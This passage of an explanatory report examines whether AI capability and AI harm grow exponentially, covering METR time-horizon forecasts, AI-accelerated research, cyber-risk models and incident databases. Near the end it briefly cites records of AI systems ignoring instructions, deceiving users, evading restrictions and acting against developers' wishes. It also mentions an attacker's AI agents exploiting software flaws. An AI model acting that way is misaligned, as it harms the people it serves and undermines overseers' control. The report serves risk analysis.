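These errors mean that the single logistic curve typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues caution against treating the table as a fair comparison, because they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, the logistic curve has an extra parameter, and METR had minimised errors on a log scale rather than a raw one. A miss of 5 minutes is trivial for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, but about as large as the original GPT-4's whole horizon. The early years therefore hardly affect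 the errors in this table, even though they provide most of the evidence for exponential growth.

The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. Two multiplied exponentials can match METR's single exponential almost perfectly if one of them contributes almost nothing, so a fit that minimised the error in this table would have done at least about as well as METR's curve. The combined curves' error was instead eight times as large as that of METR's curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted them to success on individual tasks, not to the horizons.

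### Two technologies multiplied together

The combined curves come from Ge and colleagues' theory that a language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning multiply each other's effects:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" and "reasoning" follow separate logistic curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted model, the base curve reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

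Their theorem covers a simplified case with k technologies, whose inflection points lie a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, x is time and α is at least 2. The theorem gives a formula or a range for each phase of growth:

- Up to x = 0, the product grows like e^(kx), because each technology contributes 1 to the growth rate.
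- From there to the last inflection point, it follows roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), with a growth rate of about k − x/α.
- After that, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The theorem predicts that growth slows as each technology matures, but METR's data show growth speeding up after 2024. The fitted version can allow for this speedup because its two curves can differ in steepness. A steep reasoning curve can raise the growth rate for a while, even as the base curve flattens.

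Ge and colleagues' forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. A doubling every seven months, starting from the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would have led to a horizon of about nine and a half hours by November 2026. METR measured 27 hours on its new tasks, which exceeds both forecasts.

That doesn't refute the theory behind the forecast. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. They expect a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrives. A longer horizon could mean that a breakthrough did arrive, or that reasoning has more room to improve than the early data suggested.

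### Other curves through the same data

The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) instead estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together, as exam boards do to compare students who have answered different questions. It then fits four curves to ability over time. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The table shows when AI would reach tasks that take a human one month or 125 years under each curve.

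| Growth in ability | Growth in time horizon | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | Superexponential, as fitted | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four shapes fit the existing data about equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Even the date when AI models reach one-month tasks might not settle it. The 95 percent interval for that date runs from March 2028 to May 2029 under linear growth in ability, and from March 2027 to October 2028 under quadratic growth, so a date in mid-2028 would fit both.

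The post also tries a formula in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

The post also makes a more disputed claim, that METR overstates the task length at which AI models succeed 80 percent of the time (the 80 percent horizon) by about a factor of ten, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. METR staff replied that their method already accounts for much of this variation, and the post's author agreed that the post had misdescribed the method. One METR statistician had built a similar analysis and found 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The dispute concerns the level of the horizons, and the post estimates that the difference shifts the forecast dates by no more than about a year.

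In April 2026, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures: an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon. It found none on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Of the eight curves Epoch AI compared, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best forecast the three accelerating measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

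Epoch AI fitted these lines to the logarithm of the time horizon, so they describe two exponentials with different doubling times. Growth that switches once from a slow exponential to a fast one is not superexponential, because the doubling time is constant after the switch. But several curves that keep accelerating fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact pattern.

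The WeirdML result may indicate where the acceleration came from. WeirdML gives an AI model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

People who expected fast growth have also had to revise their forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a middle 60 percent range of 15 to 40 hours. The seven-month trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure because recent growth seemed faster.

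Then Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. METR's suite has 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that AI agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

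METR's November figure of 27 hours is above the January median, but well within the January range and far below 100 hours. METR measured it on harder tasks than Cotra had in mind, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better. Still, the January forecast may have been closer than Cotra believed in March.

### What a doubled time horizon means

A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. A small improvement could therefore raise an AI model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement, even though both increases have the same height on METR's chart.

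Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, and that METR's standard fit would not reveal it. Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. People can usually split a long software project into smaller parts, so if AI agents could reliably complete tasks of about 80 hours, they might manage projects of any size by dividing the parts among themselves. Horizons could then grow superexponentially without a similar jump in the difficulty of the work any one agent can do.

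Whether AI capability is growing exponentially depends on the unit used to measure it. In METR's formula with β equal to 1, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success on any task. An AI model with a one-hour horizon completes a one-hour task 50 percent of the time, and after successive doublings that rises to 67, 80, 89 and 94 percent. If the doublings come at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially, the logarithm of the odds rises linearly, and the success rate levels off near 100 percent, though all three measure the same progress.

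Time horizons are measured in a unit people understand, but they cover a narrow range of work. Epoch AI notes that the measures where it found acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily use reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

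Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI models show much lower capability in everyday work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 should have an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times the horizon Naam drew from OpenAI's data on its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google (about 9 minutes).

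A gap that large changes estimates of what AI can do today, but it is compatible with exponential growth. If horizons on real work were always 133 times shorter than on benchmarks and doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach any given length about two years after benchmark horizons did. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, growth on real work has a longer doubling time or is not exponential. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell.

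### When AI speeds up AI research

None of these curves includes a cause. The argument for superexponential growth does, because it says that better AI will do more of the research that produces still better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages:

1. Better AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
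3. More effort produces better AI.

Such a loop doesn't automatically accelerate. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in AI increases research labour by a percent, that 1 percent more labour increases effort by b percent, and that 1 percent more accumulated effort improves AI by c percent. If computing power stays fixed, accumulated effort S grows like this:

dS/dt = r · S^(abc)

This is the generalised-growth equation for epidemics from the previous section, with the product abc in place of p. If abc equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is 1.2, each doubling of accumulated effort takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so growth is superexponential. If it is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer. Companies also keep buying computing power and hiring people, which can sustain exponential growth even when the loop alone would slow down.

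AI can therefore speed up research without making growth superexponential. If it doubles the pace of progress once and the pace then stays there, the doubling time halves and becomes fixed again.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this has begun. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and had access to its internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main result, that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Capabilities were measured with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined index. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland,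 Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

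Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the points well. Some of the apparent doubling may therefore be a one-off gain from a new family of models. METR compared one period with the one before it, which can show that progress became faster but not that it will keep getting faster.

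Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have much more than doubled research labour if it has doubled the pace of capability growth. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally (b = 0.5), researchers need four times the labour to get twice the effort from the same computing power. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour.

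Cotra raises the estimate to about 10x, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12x, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra's assumption that b is 0.5 also means that growth is superexponential only if a times c exceeds 2, which is a stricter condition.

### A different result at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

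In an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI may have begun to make a difference only recently, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant valuable help that does not yet raise the overall pace. The October finding is stronger evidence about the pace because it rests on an index that the company had tracked over time.

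### How strong is the loop?

Davidson used METR's findings on Anthropic to reassess each stage of the loop. He changed his mind most about the step from better AI to more labour, where a moderate rise in capability had produced a large increase in useful research work.

The link from labour to effort is less certain. Some economists expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out the strongest version of this view, because labour accelerated at Anthropic while computing power did not. A shortage could still slow research later. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only at larger training scales, and researchers could not find those without much more computing power.

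Davidson became only slightly more confident that extra effort leads to better AI. Some recent progress came easily, especially from reinforcement learning, so the same effort achieved more than he had expected. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has more reason to raise their confidence in this link, because something else must explain why the same researchers and computers produced more.

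Davidson concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "still could go either way". Even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. Lifland and colleagues all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the one who expected this soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

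## Does exponentially growing capability produce exponentially growing harm?

If capability keeps growing exponentially, harm may also grow exponentially, but it may instead grow linearly, jump once or level off. Which of these happens depends on how much harm each further increase in capability adds.

Suppose time horizons double at regular intervals. If yearly harm is proportional to the horizon, it doubles just as often. If it is proportional to the square root of the horizon, it still grows exponentially but takes twice as long to double. If each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of harm, harm grows linearly. If the harm requires one particular skill, it stays near zero until AI models acquire that skill, then jumps.

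| Time horizon (hours) | Harm proportional to horizon | Harm proportional to number of doublings | Harm that requires a 32-hour skill | Share of harmful tasks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6.7% |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 31% |
| 64 | 64 | 6 | 100 | 69% |
| 256 | 256 | 8 | 100 | 93% |

The figures are illustrative, and the three middle columns use arbitrary units. The last column assumes that harmful tasks have a median length of 32 hours and that the logarithm of their length follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two doublings, so about two thirds of the tasks take between 8 and 128 hours. The share within reach at a horizon of h hours is Φ(log₂(h/32)/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

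In this example, the share of harmful tasks within reach at first grows faster than capability. The share rises elevenfold as the horizon goes from 1 hour to 4, but only by a third as it goes from 64 hours to 256, because few harmful tasks remain out of reach by then. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from 1 hour to 256 takes less than two and a half years.

Harm levels off later if longer tasks do more damage. If a task that takes twice as long does twice the damage, a 16-hour horizon covers 3 percent of the possible damage, and a 256-hour horizon covers 55 percent.

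Attackers who can easily retry don't need to wait for an AI model's horizon to reach the length of their task. In METR's formula with β equal to 1, a model completes 20 percent of tasks that are four times as long as its horizon. Ten independent attempts at such a task would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. If a single failure would expose the attacker, they need a model with a much longer horizon.

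The example also assumes a fixed list of harmful tasks, but AI could add new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI has so far mainly made existing cyberattack methods faster or larger in scale.

### From possible harm to actual harm

A harmful task within reach of AI does no damage until a person or an AI agent attempts it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from each kind of attack as:

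harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The growth rates of these factors add up. If the number of attackers doubles every two years, and so does the number of attempts each of them makes, total harm doubles every year even if AI models become no more skilled. But the chance of success cannot exceed 100 percent. If 20 percent of attacks succeed today, better AI can multiply harm by at most five by raising the success rate. Harm can keep growing exponentially for long only if the number of attempts or the damage per success keeps growing.

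The number of attempts depends on how many people want to misuse AI, whether they can get access to a capable model, and what it costs to run. It also depends on autonomy, because human attackers have limited time. If AI agents can attack without supervision, the number of attacks could depend mostly on computing power. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit flaws in PaperCut, a brand of print-management software. The agents broke into their first real system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

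For accidents, exposure takes the place of the number of attempts, and it grows with the scale of deployment.

### Estimating harm from test scores

A team led by the non-profit SaferAI has tried to measure how these factors respond to better AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Their method has six steps:

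1. Choose scenarios that represent a range of attackers, targets and methods.
2. Break each attack into stages, such as gaining access to a network, and define four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, from threat reports and past cases.
4. Choose tests of AI hacking skill. The team used Cybench, a set of security-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software.
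5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by random sampling, which gives a range for expected yearly damage.

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked a single test to a single factor. The full method needs far more estimates, so nine human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers.

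In the models, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that could solve every task in both tests raised it further. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) attributes some of the increases to new capabilities and others to faster work or lower barriers to entry. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected more frequent attacks to attract the police and need more infrastructure.

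In two scenarios, expected damage fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down some attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which artificially lowered the averages. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the effect of AI.

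These results support the view that more capable AI raises expected harm, but they don't show whether that harm grows exponentially, linearly or towards a limit. They cover only three levels of capability: little or no AI, the best AI of late 2025, and AI with full marks on both tests. The models also leave out new defences. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

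Anterola and colleagues apply a similar method to all cybercrime. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates the damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this total among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much harm AI adds to each. They measure AI capability on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps.

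| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Example | Estimated harm added per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $49.9 billion |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | $55.9 billion |
| 6 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | $67.9 billion |

The three estimates lie on a straight line, $49.9 billion plus $30 billion times the success rate. Even an AI model that completed the attack every time would add only $79.9 billion in harm, 60 percent more than one that never did. Most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which the harm model treats as unaffected by success on the simulated network. It also holds the number of additional attacks fixed. Because of these assumptions, harm cannot grow exponentially in the harm model. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that autonomous agents could greatly increase the number of attacks.

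Access affects the estimates far more than success on the simulated network does. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the estimated added harm is $136 billion if anyone can download it, $68 billion if it is publicly available through the developer's servers, and $0.3 billion if only vetted customers can use it. But the researchers themselves chose the multipliers for access, and most of the other inputs, to illustrate the method.

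### When one missing skill holds attackers back

Steady progress on the parts of an attack can produce a sudden jump in complete attacks. On the simulated network, the average number of steps completed rose from 11 for a model released in November 2025 to 16 for one released in February 2026 and 22 for one released in April. No attempt completed the whole attack until April, when six of ten did.

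This can happen because a chain of steps fails if any step fails. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps. If each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the attack succeeds 19 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 72 percent of the time.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines a harm that may depend on a single difficult skill. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The most damaging kind needs what the paper calls an "elite exploit": attack code that works on widely used software and takes control of a computer without any action by its user. In April 2017, hackers leaked such exploits, which the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry, which caused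 about $1 billion of damage, and NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion. The speed suggests that obtaining the exploits had been the main obstacle.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters in each round. They asked what would happen if anyone could download an AI model without safeguards that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The median estimated chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

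That is a large increase, but it happens once. Later AI models could give the skill to the remaining three quarters of those hackers and to less skilled people, but only so many people are willing to release a worm. Once they all have the skill, expected damage would keep rising only if each of them released more worms or more destructive ones.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about SaferAI's method, doubted that breaking an attack into parts improves the forecast and guessed that experts would do better if asked directly about yearly harm. Halstead and Righetti used both approaches, but the results are hard to compare because they differ in scope. Their model, which breaks the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the potential damage, covers only the first major worm and gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The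 survey figures above are direct estimates, and the damage figure covers all such worms in 2026.

### What slows harm down

Some limits on harm have nothing to do with AI. If cybercrime cost $500 billion a year and doubled annually, after eight years it would cost $128 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Growth would have to slow well before then, because victims would run out of money or stop using the systems that exposed them.

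Steps that AI cannot help with also limit the harm. Suppose an attack requires two steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If AI makes one step certain to succeed, the overall chance rises from 1 to 10 percent, and better AI cannot raise it further unless it helps with the other step. Anterola and colleagues find this pattern in biological attacks, where language models help mainly with information, but attackers still face physical obstacles to obtaining materials and releasing an agent.

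People also adapt. Companies can withdraw an AI system that proves dangerous, and regulators can restrict who may use it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company that decides how widely to deploy AI. If its security governance is weak enough, the company may deploy less as AI becomes more capable, because a breach would do more damage. Exposure then falls as capability rises. But attackers adapt too. Murray and colleagues mention the Cl0p ransomware group, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files and now increasingly just steals them.

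### When attackers and defenders both improve

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, so harm depends partly on which side gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their efforts equally. One of their models covers zero-days, software flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not. Suppose that a system has N flaws, and that attackers' and defenders' efforts, A and D, would find that many flaws if there were enough to find. If each side searches at random, the expected number of zero-days is:

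zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 flaws, and efforts that start at 10 and double every year on both sides, the model gives:

| Year | Effort on each side | Zero-days available to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 |
| 3 | 80 | 16 |
| 4 | 160 | 0 |

In this case, harm rises and then falls as capability grows exponentially. At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to exploit. Later, defenders find nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a border that larger ones can fill. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may also find the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner.

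The pattern holds only if defenders can eventually cover every weak point and full coverage stops an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition, because large numbers of interceptors would get in each other's way. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, an average of 1 missile gets through when attackers fire 10, and 100 get through when they fire 1,000. Similarly, if an email filter always misses 1 percent of scam messages, twice as many will get through when scammers send twice as many.

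The zero-day model also leaves out the new flaws that developers introduce as they keep writing software, increasingly with AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find.

Cosandal and colleagues include this delay. In their model, defenders must discover each flaw and then patch it, while the attackers who exploit it attract others. They compare a baseline with a case in which AI doubles the rates at which flaws attract attackers and at which defenders discover and patch them:

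| | Baseline | With AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Net growth rate of attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Rate at which defenders discover a flaw | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

Each attacker attracts newcomers at a rate of 0.4 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so the number of attackers grows at a net rate of 0.15. Doubling only the first figure more than triples the net rate, to 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Attackers then multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, and the few flaws that stay open for a long time attract so many attackers that the average becomes infinite. A real average can't be infinite, because the world has a limited number of attackers and computers.

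The result also depends on the model's assumption that AI doesn't increase the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and then leave. If AI doubled that rate too, the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, fewer than the original 34. The example shows that equal improvements need not preserve the balance, but it doesn't show which side AI favours.

In other models, the outcome depends on who adopts AI and whether defenders cooperate. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that successful exploits rise disproportionately if attackers use AI more than defenders do. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the attacker's advantage can grow in proportion to the number of places to attack, but this effect disappears if a warning from one place fully helps protect all the others.

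Some experimental evidence suggests that defenders can keep up. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a contest between AI agents on 23 simulated systems, in which defenders patched 54 percent of flaws and attackers gained initial access in 28 percent of cases. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep the systems running and prevent every intrusion, which is closer to what a real company needs.

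A delay in defence does not by itself make harm grow exponentially. Suppose defenders always have the AI capabilities that attackers had a year earlier. If time horizons double every seven months, attackers' horizons are 3.3 times as long as defenders'. If they double every 3.6 months, the ratio is ten. Faster progress therefore makes a one-year delay more dangerous, but the ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does. If harm depends on this ratio, it will grow only if the delay lengthens or progress speeds up again.

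### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect harm to grow more slowly than capability. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society, each of which happens at its own pace. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind capability because institutions and regulations change slowly.

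Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that test scores measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic effects. In a presentation of the essay, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products". In a later post, *AGI is not a milestone*, they deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Their main answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm.

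The argument is strongest for accidents. An AI model cannot give a patient the wrong dose in a hospital that has not adopted it, however capable the model is. But slow adoption can still be exponential. If the number of hospitals using an AI system doubles every three years, the number of accidents will too, unless the system becomes safer. Adoption must eventually level off, but by then the number of accidents may have grown many times over.

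*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether the argument is right. A more substantial objection is that misuse doesn't have to wait for careful institutions, because criminals need no regulator's approval and can tolerate tools that often fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that cyber defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to check their quality, while attackers face no such constraint.

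Capable agents may also reach organisations that have never adopted AI. The victims of the PaperCut campaign only had to be running vulnerable software exposed to the internet. Agents that act against their developers' wishes could reach such organisations in the same way. For these harms, exposure is measured by the number of connected computers, which is already enormous.

Slow adoption can even increase such harms. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI for patient care may be just as slow to adopt it for network security.

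## Do rising counts of AI incidents show that harm is rising?

Models of attackers, defenders and adoption don't establish how fast harm increases with capability. Several organisations count harms directly, and their counts are rising, in one case by almost half every year. But the number of reported incidents also depends on how many people use AI and how many harms are noticed and recorded. Growth in either could make the count rise exponentially even if AI were becoming safer to use.

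### How the main records are made

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a crowd-sourced collection, mostly of news reports, that covers any alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system. Contributors submit articles, and human editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. By about May 2026, only 123 named contributors had made 84 percent of the database's 5,866 submissions (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

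The database lists 98 incidents for 2022, 149 for 2023 and 215 for 2024. That is average growth of 48 percent a year, or a doubling every 21 months. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the count for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October.

Growth has probably continued since. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, a pace of nearly 590 a year. The database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed Incident 1697 by 21 September, which implies a similar pace in August and September. But these figures count incidents by the date editors added them, and the events themselves may be much older. For example, Incident 1697 concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman, and the article behind it describes the officer's later guilty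 plea.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor that relies on software instead of volunteers. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. Mengesha and colleagues found that hazards made up 37 percent of the monitor's 14,530 entries. The software also processes news in four-day windows, so a story that is reported again a week later can become a second entry.

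The OECD monitor grew from about 17,050 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 18,700 at the end of October, an increase of 10 percent, or roughly 37 entries a day. The AIID adds about 1.5 a day, even though the two probably draw on much of the same news. A running total cannot fall, so these figures don't show whether new entries are becoming more frequent. The OECD notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news. Coverage of AI in general has therefore grown faster than coverage of incidents, and that growth may account for some of the rise in entries.

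The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publishes an incident tracker that uses language models to classify the AIID's reports by type of harm, severity and other features (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). It is sometimes mistaken for a third count, but it relies on the AIID's reports, so if the AIID's count rises because volunteers work harder, MIT's rises too.

The tracker's total has grown steadily, but some categories are growing much faster and others are shrinking. Booth reports that malicious uses of AI, mainly scams and disinformation, rose eightfold between 2022 and 2025, which amounts to doubling every year. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

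The Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for posts by users whose AI systems ignored instructions, deceived them or evaded restrictions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains that safety tests can provoke behaviour that might never occur in ordinary use, so researchers also need evidence from outside the laboratory. The Observatory recorded 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July.

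### Three growth rates in one count

The number of reported harms is the product of three factors:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting propensity

Exposure times harm per exposure gives total harm. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, as long as each rate is the change in the natural logarithm:

growth of reports = growth of exposure + growth of harm per exposure + growth of reporting propensity

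If any one factor grows exponentially while the others stay constant, reports grow exponentially at the same rate. Each row of this table shows a different way for reports to grow by 50 percent a year:

| What is happening | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Reporting propensity | Reports | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI more | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Each use becomes more dangerous | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
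| People report more harms | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1 |
| More use, safer use, more reporting | × 2 | × 0.375 | × 2 | × 1.5 | × 0.75 |

After five years, the number of reports is 7.6 times as high in every row. Total harm is also 7.6 times as high if people use AI more or if each use has become more dangerous. If only reporting has changed, total harm is the same as at the start. In the bottom row, total harm has fallen by three quarters.

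The share of harms that people record cannot exceed 100 percent, so growth that comes from better reporting must eventually stop. But if people record 1 percent of harms today and that share grows by 50 percent a year, it will take more than eleven years to reach the limit.

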